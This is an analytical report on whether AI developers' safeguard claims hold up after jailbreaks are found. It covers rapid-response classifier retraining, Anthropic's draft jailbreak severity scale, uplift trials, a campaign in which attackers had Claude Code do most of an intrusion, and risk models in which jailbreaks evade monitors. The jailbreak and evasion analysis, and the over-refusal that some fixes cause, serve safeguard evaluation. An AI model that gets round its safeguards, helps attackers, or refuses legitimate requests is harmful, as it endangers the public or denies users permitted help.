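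## Does fixing a jailbreak restore the claim?

Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with a classifier that it says blocks Amazon's technique. Whether a fix like this restores a safeguard claim depends on what the developer claimed. A quick fix fulfills a promise to respond quickly. But if the developer claimed that jailbreaks take a lot of skilled work to find, blocking one doesn't show how long the next will take to find.

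### How rapid response works

Rapid response usually starts with a report from a bounty hunter, a tester or a firm that watches forums. The developer reproduces the jailbreak, has a language model write many variants of it, and retrains a classifier on those variants and on harmless requests. Before releasing the new classifier, the developer checks how many unfamiliar variants get through and how many harmless requests the classifier blocks.

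*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested this method on three models, each guarded by a small classifier. The researchers took one successful example of each of six known jailbreaking strategies and had a language model attempt 1,000 variants per strategy. Retraining the classifier cut the success rate of further attacks using the same strategies by a factor of more than 240, and of attacks using altered versions the classifier had not seen by a factor of more than 15. Most of the benefit came from the variants. Across both kinds of attack, about 12% succeeded after training on the original examples alone, compared with about 1.3% after training with all the variants added.

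In a more realistic test for its ASL-3 report, Anthropic split about 16,000 prompts from its first bounty into an earlier and a later half, then trained a classifier on variants of the earlier ones. The share of later prompts that succeeded fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it one or two hours, although deploying it could take days longer.

### What a fix can show

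A fix can show that the developer has blocked the reported jailbreak, that it has also blocked close variants, or that new jailbreaks have become harder to find. Only the last supports a claim about how hard the safeguards are to bypass.

OpenAI's fix for its best automated jailbreak of GPT-5.6 is an example of blocking a reported jailbreak. OpenAI specifies that the 0% success rate after the fix is "for this attack".

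Anthropic's experiment is good evidence that fixing one jailbreak can also block related ones, because bounty hunters wrote the later prompts themselves. But they wrote those prompts to beat the old classifier. Someone attacking the new classifier would revise prompts that failed, and the experiment doesn't measure how long that person would need to succeed again.

The average also doesn't show how many people produced the remaining successes. If the two halves were equal in size, about 880 of the 8,000 later prompts worked against the old classifier and about 42 still worked against the new one. Anthropic has little to worry about if 42 different people each got one lucky answer, but if one person got all 42 with a new approach, that person still has a working jailbreak.

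Anthropic expects the system as a whole to become more robust as it fixes jailbreaks, because training against one category can also block entirely different ones. But it expects some attacks to get around these measures completely and require new kinds of defense, which could take weeks or months to build.

### OpenAI's evidence on Astra

OpenAI reruns old attacks as regression tests to check that earlier fixes still work. These tests are necessary because jailbreaks can carry over from one model to the next. In *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, the security vendor 0DIN claims that eleven jailbreaks in its catalog worked on Fable 5 within hours of the model's release, though 0DIN has an interest in making its catalog look valuable. The claim doesn't necessarily conflict with the prelaunch test in which Fable 5 resisted 30 publicly known techniques, since that test covered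 only harmful cyber requests.

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI found no material regressions on the old jailbreaks it tried. Previously reported cyber jailbreaks and systematic variations of known attacks produced no qualifying exploits on its benchmark. This is evidence that OpenAI blocked both the old jailbreaks and similar ones, but its search for new techniques still found more jailbreaks.

OpenAI's figures don't show whether the new jailbreaks took longer to find than those of GPT-5.6. OpenAI reports about 200,000 hours of AI chip time for one part of the Astra search and more than 700,000 for GPT-5.6, but the Astra figure leaves out the computing used by the attacking models. OpenAI also says its attackers have become more efficient, so an hour of chip time now allows a more thorough search.

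OpenAI's most quoted figure is that Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap is much too large to be chance (the 95% confidence intervals are 88.4–94.4% and 53.9–64.1%). But the test is a fixed set of prompts that attacking models wrote to jailbreak earlier GPT models, so Sol and GPT-5.5 started at a disadvantage. If two models are equally easy to jailbreak but have different weak points, a test made of prompts that beat the first will make the second look much stronger.

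The biology results show how unrepresentative such a set can be. GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 10.3% of the severe biological prompts in the jailbreak set, but it gave safe answers to 94.3% of the requests in OpenAI's regular severe-biology test. Astra refused 98.2% of the same jailbreak prompts. OpenAI says the older models' low scores are expected and don't represent their performance in ordinary use.

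OpenAI did guard against the possibility that Astra had merely learned to recognize the attacks it was trained on. Half the prompts in each set came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. Even if Astra refused every prompt from the familiar attacker, it must have refused at least 83% of the others to reach 91.5% overall. So its training carried over to an unfamiliar attacker, though that attacker had also targeted older models.

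It is also hard to tell from a refusal rate how much effort an attack would take. If an attacker could keep drawing fresh prompts as good as those in the cyber set, they would need about 2.4 tries on average to get past Sol's refusals and about 12 to get past Astra's. That is five times as many, but 12 tries would still take only a few minutes. OpenAI ran this test without its classifiers, monitoring and bans, so the full system should be harder to beat than the refusals alone.

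Another of OpenAI's tests comes closer to measuring how much effort a jailbreak takes. Attackers converse with the model and adjust their approach to its answers, and the model passes only if it withholds unsafe help in every one of a set number of attempts. Astra did better than earlier models, against attackers quite unlike those in its training. This is the best evidence OpenAI gives that new jailbreaks of the model itself have become harder to find. But OpenAI chose the attackers, and people outside the company may find approaches that these attackers never try.

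### Software patches

Outsiders also find flaws in commercial software, and customers don't usually conclude from one patched flaw that a product is insecure. *Securing AI Through Defense in Depth*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, applies this view to AI. It argues that flaws will always exist, so defenders should aim to make attacks more difficult, expensive and risky.

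The comparison supports releasing AI models with imperfect safeguards, but it gives less support to the idea that fixing a jailbreak is like patching a bug. An engineer can often find the lines of code that cause a flaw, change them, and explain why the attack no longer works. Because a jailbreak has no such lines to change, the developer retrains the classifier on examples and has to test it to find out how far the effect reaches. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, describes jailbreaks as "fundamental to machine learning". Under Anthropic's draft scale for cyber jailbreaks, a jailbreak can be rated more severe if it exploits a fundamental ability and will take a long time to patch.

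Unlike most software patches, jailbreak fixes also often remove behavior that users want, as Moussouris argued about the repairs in Amazon's report. A patch that stops a program from leaking passwords removes nothing its users want, but a classifier that stops a model from repairing insecure code takes away something programmers use every day.

In some ways AI developers have an easier job than software vendors. A software patch protects only the people who install it, while a company that runs a model on its own servers can protect every user at once. Attackers can also study a software patch to work out what the flaw was, as Anthropic points out. They can probe a new classifier but can't examine its internals.

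### Are new jailbreaks getting rarer?

Suppose a model has 10 universal jailbreaks, all equally easy to find, and the developer fixes five of them. Finding another will then take twice as long on average. If the model has 10,000, fixing five makes almost no difference. Nobody can count undiscovered jailbreaks, but we can measure how long people take to find each new one. If that time keeps rising, the fixes are probably removing a large share of the remaining jailbreaks, or the developer is improving the safeguards in other ways.

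A fix should be judged by the number of jailbreaks found per hour of work by people of similar skill. A fall in the number of reports is not enough, because people may have stopped looking. Even the hourly rate can mislead when few jailbreaks are found. If search times are exponentially distributed, and testers find five jailbreaks before a fix and five after it, the average time to find one would have to rise about 3.7-fold for the increase to be statistically significant at the 95% level.

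If people keep finding jailbreaks at the same rate with the same effort, the fixes haven't made finding them harder. A developer's claim that a universal jailbreak takes 2,000 expert hours can still be true, as long as each new one keeps taking 2,000 hours. But UK AISI kept finding universal cyber jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 despite OpenAI's fixes, often within hours. OpenAI adds that UK AISI expects more testing to turn up "similar jailbreaks", which suggests that the fixes may not have covered even close variants of the jailbreaks already found.

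OpenAI could answer that the testers were improving too. Davies says in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, that attacks become more sophisticated as defenses improve. UK AISI's times might have stayed short because its experts learned as fast as OpenAI made repairs. If so, someone new to the system would now find it harder to bypass than before. But criminals also learn, and they can read about new methods. CNAS argues that a new generation of attacks has made jailbreaks easier to find again, so a bypass time measured last year may overstate how long a bypass takes today.

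Participants in Anthropic's bounties needed nearly four times as many queries per high-risk jailbreak against its production system as against its older classifiers. This is the clearest sign of progress, though it rests on a single find. The improvement came with a redesigned classifier system, so it isn't evidence that patching individual jailbreaks has the same effect.

### Before the fix, and without one

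The policy Anthropic followed in 2025 required it to fix jailbreaks quickly enough to keep them from meaningfully increasing an attacker's ability to cause a catastrophe. Attackers can use a jailbreak as soon as one of them finds it, but a developer's response time starts only when the developer learns of it. If a criminal finds a jailbreak 40 days before a bounty hunter reports it, and the developer fixes it in two days, the criminal has had 42 days to use it.

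Peng and colleagues say that rapid response works best if most people who find jailbreaks are well-meaning and use methods similar to those of malicious attackers. It also works better for misuse that takes many exchanges with the model, because the developer has time to step in. They warn that it may be inadequate where a single answer can cause serious harm. Attackers who learn how a developer's rapid response works may also design jailbreaks to get around it.

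Someone could also buy an unreported jailbreak. Anthropic considers this unlikely to help anyone build a weapon, mainly because bounty hunters and others would probably find the same jailbreak. It makes the same argument about attackers who find their own.

That argument is strongest if there are few jailbreaks to find. If there are 1,000, all equally easy to find, and bounty hunters report 50, the chance that the seller's jailbreak is among them is only 5%. If each fix also blocks nine relatives that no other fix covers, the chance that the developer has blocked the seller's jailbreak rises to 50%. So blocking relatives matters even more for private jailbreaks than for public ones, and it's the only way rapid response can stop a jailbreak that nobody reports.

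### What each fix costs

Fixes can make a model less useful. The new Fable 5 classifier, for example, flagged more ordinary coding requests. In Anthropic's rapid-response test, retraining a classifier raised the share of harmless questions it blocked from 17.9% to 21.5% on a set of difficult graduate-level biology questions. Few users ask such questions, so the rate in ordinary use would be much lower. But ten fixes that each added as much would leave the classifier blocking more than half of the set. Anthropic thinks it can probably limit the increase by training on more harmless advanced biology, but it doesn't report trying this.

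A developer can also make a model look more robust by having it refuse more requests. On SecureBio's own set of biological requests, Astra's safeguards refused 82.9% of the dangerous requests, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but they also refused 4.7% of the harmless ones, up from 1%. On OpenAI's broader tests, Astra refused fewer harmless requests than its predecessors, so added caution probably doesn't explain most of its improvement on the jailbreak tests. It may explain more of the results for GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model that refused 87.5% of the cyber jailbreak prompts. OpenAI notes that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

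## Does a jailbreak matter if its output gives an attacker little?

Because fixes can make a model less useful, a developer has good reason to ask whether a jailbreak is worth fixing. It may decide that the output helps attackers so little that the jailbreak hardly matters. Anthropic made this argument in reply to both Pliny and Amazon.

The reply that a jailbreak's output gives an attacker little works best when the developer's claim was about uplift. Suppose a company says its safeguards keep people from getting much more help causing harm than they could find elsewhere, and someone jailbreaks the model into describing a flaw that free scanning software detects. The company's claim is still true, since an attacker with the jailbreak is no better off than one with the scanner. Blocking the output wouldn't prevent any attacks, and it would hinder programmers who need the same information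 to repair their software.

When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back, it wrote that the model, unlike Mythos 5, "provides no such unique offensive capabilities". The publicly known details of Amazon's unpublished report don't contradict this, because Anthropic found that weaker models could produce the same output. To refute the claim, a critic would have to get Fable 5 to do something that other available models and tools can't.

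The argument that a jailbreak's output gives an attacker little is less useful for defending Anthropic's claims about its classifiers. In a July 2026 post, Anthropic lists exploit development among the activities it expects Fable 5's classifiers to block. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to write code demonstrating an exploit. By that standard the classifiers failed, even though small, older models could write the same code. So a jailbreak can show that a classifier doesn't block what it is meant to block without showing that the model gives attackers new abilities.

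### Anthropic's severity scale

In the same post, Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). It has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. A grader rates a jailbreak by scoring it on four axes and adding up the scores.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
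| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Widely available tools or weaker models can do the same | It gives expert-level output or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | It works on a single flaw | It works on many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn the known technique into an attack | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
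| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is public, or easy enough to find that it might as well be |

If the capability gain is zero, the grader stops there and rates the jailbreak CJS-0, however broad or easy to find it is. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level, which Anthropic may raise but not lower. It may raise the level if, for example, the jailbreak uncovers a serious unknown flaw in widely used software or becomes more dangerous when combined with other unfixed jailbreaks.

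Mitchell (2026) describes two of Anthropic's examples in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behavior for many kinds of attack is rated CJS-4. A harmless demonstration of SQL injection (a decades-old way of attacking databases) that anyone could copy from a tutorial is rated CJS-0.

Anthropic's other example is Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging program that a huge number of other programs relied on. The flaw became public in December 2021. Anthropic imagines someone jailbreaking a model into finding it at different times, with the model doing the same thing each time. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is CJS-0. In December 2021, Anthropic assumes, no other tool or model could have found it, so the jailbreak would have been much more severe.

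This is a sensible way to decide which jailbreak to fix first, and it clarifies the disagreement between Anthropic and the government in June. CyberScoop reports that officials reasoned that if US researchers could jailbreak Fable 5, so could foreign adversaries. Their argument was about how easily a jailbreak can be found, while Anthropic's reply was about how much capability it adds. The officials had a good point about discoverability, since Amazon's discretion doesn't stop other people from finding a simple technique themselves. The draft scale handles this badly, because a simple technique that a trusted reporter keeps secret fits the descriptions of both the highest and the lowest score. But discoverability matters only if the jailbreak gives adversaries something, so the officials' argument was incomplete without evidence of a capability gain.

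The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, has since proposed a similar scale. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the scale also has four axes and a baseline that changes over time. The Forum cautions that a zero doesn't mean the jailbreak is harmless or that developers should ignore it. It is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scale before then.

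### The baseline keeps rising

Other companies' releases can make a jailbreak less severe even if the jailbroken model and its safeguards stay the same. For example, Anthropic tested GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI that anyone can download, on a benchmark of building working exploits for Google's Chrome browser. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 runs, while Claude Mythos succeeded in 56. A difference that small could easily be chance. On a harder test, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time and Mythos 6%, while two other downloadable models never succeeded. After Anthropic removed GLM-5.3's safeguards, the model refused only 6% of harmful requests.

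Anthropic has a commercial interest in making a free competitor look dangerous, but the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also found that GLM-5.3 could automate exploits about as well as Mythos. Running GLM-5.3 without safeguards takes more computing power than some attackers can get.

In June 2026, a jailbreak that unlocked all of Fable 5's ability to write exploits would have been very serious, because Anthropic said no other model wrote exploits as well as Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 with fewer safeguards. Now that GLM-5.3 is available, the same jailbreak would score lower for capability gain, perhaps much lower. It would therefore be less likely to contradict Anthropic's claim that its safeguards work, even though the safeguards would be no better.

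The total risk would have gone up, though. When a competitor releases a powerful model with weak safeguards, attackers can do more harm even without Fable 5. A jailbreak of Fable 5 then adds less, but only because attackers are already better equipped.

Rising baselines can also hide a gradual increase in risk. Suppose each new generation of models makes a certain attack 15% more likely to succeed than the one before. A developer that compares its model with the previous generation would report little uplift every time, but after ten generations the attack would be about four times as likely to succeed (1.15^10 ≈ 4). A fixed baseline, like the 2023 tools that Anthropic used in May 2025 to assess help with weapons, avoids this problem.

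A company deciding how urgently to fix a jailbreak should compare the output with what attackers can get today. But it should use a fixed baseline if it is claiming that releasing powerful models hasn't made the world much more dangerous. A CJS-0 rating doesn't support that broader claim.

It's also unclear whether the baseline should include other models that attackers would first have to jailbreak. The argument for including them is that attackers can use them. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports hundreds of reliable jailbreaks in the two weakest models tested, and argues that overall security depends greatly on the weakest frontier models people can reach. Anthropic's older models are also easier to jailbreak than Fable 5. 0DIN reports that 91 jailbreaks in its catalog worked on Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models Anthropic used for comparison, and 11 worked on Fable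 5, though Fable 5's suspension cut that testing short.

But suppose a published prompt makes five companies' models write an exploit that no tool could write before. Each company could truthfully say that its own model adds nothing, because attackers can get the exploit from the other four. If all five reason this way, none treats the jailbreak as serious, even though it has given attackers a new ability. To avoid this, graders should compare the output with what attackers could do before anyone had the prompt.

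0DIN's scoring system takes nearly the opposite approach. *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives a jailbreak up to 4 of its 10 points for working on many companies' models and does not score uplift. This makes sense for a company that sells warnings about widespread weaknesses, but a prompt that gets every model to recite a tutorial would earn those 4 points while giving an attacker nothing. Anthropic's scale handles such cases better, provided that graders choose the baseline carefully.

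### What a demonstration leaves out

People who report jailbreaks usually stop once they have shown that the technique works. They often test it on a flaw that is already public, so they can check the answer without putting anyone at risk. But a public flaw is part of the baseline, so the output scores zero for capability gain. A grader who judges the technique by that output would never consider its breadth, even though the same technique might also find flaws that nobody knows about.

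Suppose a researcher discovers a way to make a model search any program for flaws, and demonstrates it by having the model find Log4Shell. The jailbreak is CJS-0 if the grader rates the output, but might be CJS-3 if the grader rates the technique. It is similarly unclear whether to rate Amazon's finding by its output or its technique.

Graders should therefore try the technique on harder tasks themselves. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes a test they could copy. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 ten challenges, each a hacking operation with several stages, and ran each one five times. With the normal safeguards, all 50 runs ended at the first prompt. With the settings for approved security testers, no run was blocked and Claude completed 34 of the 50.

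The gap between 0 and 34 shows how much ability the safeguards were holding back on this benchmark. A grader could run the same 50 trials with a jailbreak. If the model completed 2, the jailbreak would have unlocked only a small part of that ability, while 30 would mean it had unlocked nearly all of it. The grader would then run the best freely available models on the same challenges, because the jailbreak would give an attacker little uplift if those models also completed 30.

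AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* argues that narrow jailbreaks can still be dangerous, citing the government's action against Fable 5. That action shows officials were worried, but it doesn't show that the output would have helped an attacker. Anthropic's rule about raising the level supports the argument better because it also covers narrow jailbreaks.

### Help for experts and help for novices

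Graders using the CJS scale ask whether a jailbreak helps experts "and not only novices". They also give lower scores to output that an expert must sort through to separate the good from the bad. Anthropic's ASL-3 threshold for weapons instead concerns help for people with only a basic scientific education. So what counts as little help depends on the field.

In cybersecurity, the number of attackers a jailbreak helps matters as well as their skill. The argument for focusing on experts is that less skilled attackers already have plenty of ready-made tools. But suppose, with invented numbers, that one jailbreak makes 200 experts 10% more productive, which is like adding 20 experts. Another lets 1% of 20,000 amateurs carry out attacks they couldn't before, which adds 200 attackers. The amateurs will mostly hit poorly defended targets, but OpenAI says it wants its safeguards to prevent exactly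 those attacks.

The scale takes some account of novices. According to Mitchell, a jailbreak can also count as severe if it greatly reduces the expertise, time or resources that an attack requires. But a grader could still easily give a low score to help that only a novice needs. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) advises developers to state their assumptions about different attackers, from novices to advanced persistent threat groups (skilled, well-funded hackers, often working for a state). If graders did the same and scored each group separately, "little uplift" would be much clearer.

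Risk also depends on what the attacker lacks besides knowledge. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* gives the example of a model that can explain uranium enrichment but can't supply centrifuges. Someone who already has centrifuges may gain a great deal from an explanation that is useless to people without them.

### Who can judge uplift

A jailbreaker who gets a model to describe a dangerous weapon shouldn't publish the description, so other people can't check how much it would help an attacker. They have to rely on the jailbreaker's and the company's accounts, which may conflict. Even people who know about a report can describe it differently. According to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), several people familiar with Amazon's concerns said the concerns centered on code that demonstrates flaws. Moussouris described the same findings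 as defensive work. Both descriptions can be accurate, because defenders and attackers use the same kind of code.

Most jailbreakers can't judge the output either. An answer about chemistry may be long, detailed and wrong, and someone without training in chemistry won't notice. This problem is smaller in cybersecurity, because a researcher can run an exploit on an isolated computer to see whether it works, whereas nobody can responsibly test instructions for a biological weapon by following them.

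Anthropic's bounties compare a jailbroken answer with an unguarded model's answer. This shows whether the jailbreak got past the safeguards, but if the unguarded model is wrong, a matching answer is wrong too. Independent companies mostly measure how often safeguards fail. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, for example, estimates that a single jailbreak attempt about chemical weapons has a 5.7% chance of success against Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% against GPT-6.2 Astra. Those figures are useful for comparing safeguards, but they don't measure how much a successful attempt would help someone build a weapon.

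The developer can judge how much a jailbreak helps an attacker better than outsiders can, because it can run its model without safeguards, hire experts and search its logs for real misuse. But it also chooses the baseline and wants to sell the product it is grading, which could bias its judgment. The rule against lowering a CJS level doesn't prevent this bias, since a developer can be too lenient when it assigns the original scores.

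The logs can also be misleading. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a new method in which Claude briefly assesses the safety of each conversation after it answers. On Fable 5, the method flagged 94% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated high-priority, with false alarms in 1% of cases. The paper reports that since June 2026 the method has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. There may therefore have been misuse in the past even when Anthropic found no sign of it.

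Outside experts with confidential access, such as SecureBio and UK AISI, are probably the best judges of how much a jailbreak's output would help an attacker. They can look at dangerous output without publishing it, and they don't profit from the model's release.

### A laboratory trial

The most direct way to measure uplift is to give a model to some people but not others, and compare how well they do. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* with 153 people who had little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone.

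Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked without human help on five tasks that together model making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The main measure was how many completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) did so, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

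The models' safety classifiers were off during the trial. A jailbreak can at best give a user what the unguarded model would have said, so the trial tested roughly how much a perfect jailbreak of those classifiers would have helped a novice. For those novices, in that period, the reply that a jailbreak gives an attacker little looks fairly good.

However, only nine people finished, so the trial couldn't measure the effect precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. Even if AI had doubled the chance of success, a trial this small would probably have missed it.

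Other results suggest that AI helped a little. Of the people with AI, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner. A larger share of the people with AI also reached each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

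The models' mistakes explain part of the small effect. They often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, so although participants with AI placed their first orders sooner, they were no more likely to order the right things. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI came to find it less helpful, while those without it grew more convinced it would have helped them.

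The trial doesn't show that a jailbreak of a late-2026 model would be equally unhelpful. Newer models may make fewer mistakes about sequences and materials, which would remove one obstacle participants faced. They may help less with the hands-on skill the work requires. The trial also didn't measure how much a model would help trained scientists, who could notice its mistakes, or someone willing to spend a year on the project instead of eight weeks.

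If an unguarded model gave novices almost no help in 2025, safeguards on that model couldn't have prevented much harm either. Developers who cite the trial to argue that jailbreaks of those models weren't dangerous therefore can't also claim that their safeguards kept novices from something dangerous.

### An espionage campaign

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that it had disrupted a spying campaign by a group it called GTG-1002. Zhang and colleagues write that suspected state-sponsored attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to try to break into roughly thirty organizations. Claude carried out most of the operation on its own.

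The attackers could hand most of the work to Claude, which saved them skilled labor and may have let them attack more organizations at once. A grader looking at Claude's outputs one at a time might still have scored most of them low for capability gain, because the attackers presumably had skills and tools already, and ordinary software can do many steps of a break-in, such as scanning a network. We don't know how many organizations they would have attacked without Claude, but their choice to use a model from an American company that could detect them and cut them off is some evidence of uplift.

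The campaign doesn't contradict Anthropic's ASL-3 efficacy claim from May 2025, because that claim covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, not hacking. Anthropic's usage policy forbids harmful uses of Claude, but it doesn't claim that safeguards will stop people from breaking the rules. If Anthropic made no separate claim about its cyber safeguards, the attack didn't refute any specific promise. That would mean its claims left out a kind of misuse that was already happening, not that its safeguards worked.

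The campaign does refute the belief that Claude's safeguards kept skilled attackers from getting substantial help. Criminal groups and hacktivists (people who hack for political reasons) now run similar campaigns, according to a September 2026 Anthropic report cited by Zhang and colleagues.

GTG-1002 also suggests that the severity scale should rate everything a jailbreak lets an attacker do from start to finish. The scale already gives a high score to a jailbreak that greatly speeds up experts, and one that lets a model do most of the experts' work in a campaign should qualify. But if a grader compares single answers with what a scanner or a weaker model can produce, a jailbreak that automates a whole attack could look nearly harmless.

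## Can a safeguard claim stand while jailbreaks are expected?

A developer can admit that a jailbreak would give an attacker real help and still defend its safeguards. It can say that it never promised perfect protection, that it expected people to find some jailbreaks, and that an attacker who has one must still get past other obstacles to hurt anyone.

An insurer reasons in much the same way. It expects some houses to burn down, so one fire doesn't show that its premiums are too low. It would have to reconsider them if fires were much more common than it had assumed, or if one fire could destroy a whole street. The developer's reply likewise depends on its assumptions about how often its safeguards fail and whether they fail together.

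### OpenAI's argument for releasing GPT-5.6

OpenAI makes this argument in the GPT-5.6 card. It says severe harm requires a chain of successful steps, and it designed safeguards along the whole chain so that an attacker who completes one step still can't get the model to enable severe harm. In biology, it worries less about a single answer getting past one layer, because it thinks an attacker would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting and would keep running into refusals and bans. In hacking, it concentrates on three catastrophes: a break-in to industrial control systems, a self-spreading attack on widely used software, and a multibillion-dollar intrusion into international banking.

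This argument holds up well for narrow jailbreaks but less well for universal ones, because someone with a universal jailbreak doesn't face a new refusal at every step. Some of UK AISI's jailbreaks kept working on GPT-5.6 throughout long hacking tasks. For those tasks, the model's refusals and the real-time blocks together amounted to one obstacle, which the testers often got past within hours. An attacker would still face account bans and need other resources, such as staff and money.

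Some of OpenAI's reasons for releasing the models don't depend on how strong the safeguards are. The company says GPT-5.6 is better at finding and fixing software flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks. It concludes that broad access currently helps defenders more than attackers, and that defenders should use this opportunity before it narrows. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) objects to government-controlled access as a long-term default because it would keep the best tools from defenders and other users. OpenAI did first release the models to a small group of partners at the US government's request, and it used this preview to look for weaknesses and learn how often the safeguards got in the way of legitimate work.

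The argument about defenders concerns net benefit, but OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires it to sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm. Broad access could help defenders more than attackers and still leave too much risk. An estimate of how much defenders' repairs reduce the damage from attacks would connect the argument to the requirement, but the card gives none. The poorly defended targets that OpenAI says it wants to protect from less skilled attackers will probably also get repairs last.

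### Turning testers' hours into risk

To decide whether a set of barriers is good enough, we need a threshold and a way to compare test results with it. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the example safety case by Clymer and colleagues as one way to do this. The imaginary developer in that safety case estimates how long its safeguards delay an attacker, and then how much that delay reduces risk.

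The developer starts by asking experts to write a set of harmful requests that covers the path to a particular catastrophe. It hires skilled testers, pays them a bonus for getting past the safeguards, and makes sure they hold no shares in the company. The testers try to get the requests answered, and the developer grades each answer from 0 (no help at all) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model). It also records how many requests each tester has gotten answered after each amount of time.

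The developer tests account bans separately, since constant bans would interrupt the search for jailbreaks. It tells testers when it would have banned them and adds time to their scores instead. Another team measures how long it takes to get around the identity checks and open a new account.

Combining these results gives E(r), the time an attacker loses to the safeguards while getting r requests answered. If an attacker with an unguarded model makes Q requests a day, then r requests take r/Q days. With safeguards they take r/Q + E(r) days. The model assumes that the attacker's chance of success depends only on the requests answered so far:

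P_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = P_unguarded(r/Q)

For example, suppose that the safeguards cost an attacker two days of jailbreaking for every day of useful work. After 60 days he has made 20 days' progress, and after 20 days he has made about a week's. Suppose also that with an unguarded model an attacker has a 1% chance of success after a week, 4% after 20 days and 10% after 60 days. If three quarters of attackers give up after 20 days and the rest after 60, their average chance of success is 5.5% without safeguards and 1.75% with them. (All these numbers are invented.)

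The developer uses this average as P, the chance of success, and estimates yearly risk as a × D × P. It then compares the resulting uplift with its threshold.

Clymer and colleagues assume an attack takes at least two weeks and a fixed number of independent attempts are spread evenly over the year. They also assume that an attacker makes the same requests in the same order with or without safeguards, gains nothing from requests beyond a fixed number a day, and benefits from the model only by saving time. The last assumption could be badly wrong because a model might also suggest a plan the attacker would never have thought of.

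The example developer also retrains its safeguards on new jailbreaks every 24 hours, whereas Anthropic estimates that adjusting its classifiers takes 1 to 10 days. It buys jailbreaks on black markets whenever the price falls to what a novice might pay.

### When someone publishes a jailbreak

The "what if" simulation in the safety case models a universal jailbreak suddenly becoming available to everyone. Simulated attackers start their projects at random times, and their chances of success rise slowly while the safeguards work. At a chosen moment, the safeguards stop working. The program calculates how long each attacker would have needed to get equally far with an unguarded model, and the attacker then progresses at the unguarded speed.

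Risk rises quickly and then levels off at a higher rate. Risk takes three months to cross the threshold and a fix is allowed one month, so the developer has to notice the jailbreak within about two months. A jailbreak known to only a few attackers would raise risk more slowly, but the developer would probably also take longer to notice it.

The simulation keeps the number of attempts fixed after the release, but publicity might attract people who would never have looked for a jailbreak themselves. If publicity doubled the number of attempts, the total risk would double and cross the threshold sooner, even though each attempt would be no more likely to succeed. To stay conservative, a developer would have to include such an increase in its simulation.

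### A small calculation

The example below, with invented numbers, treats an attack as three steps. An attacker has a 0.2 chance of obtaining a jailbreak. If he gets one, he has a 0.3 chance of avoiding detection. If he does both, he has a 0.5 chance of turning the model's output into harm. The chance that he succeeds at everything is

0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.03

The developer has said it will tolerate up to 0.05, so its claim is true. It stays true even if a tester finds a jailbreak, because the developer already assumed that one attacker in five would get one. The other rows show what happens when a finding changes one of the three figures.

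| Situation | Obtains a jailbreak | Avoids detection | Causes harm | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As the developer assumed | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| Someone publishes the jailbreak | 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| The jailbreak usually fools the monitor too | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| Attackers who avoid detection have much longer to work | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.054 |

The developer's claim fails in all three changed situations. If someone publishes a jailbreak that also evades the monitor, the total is 0.45, nine times the tolerance.

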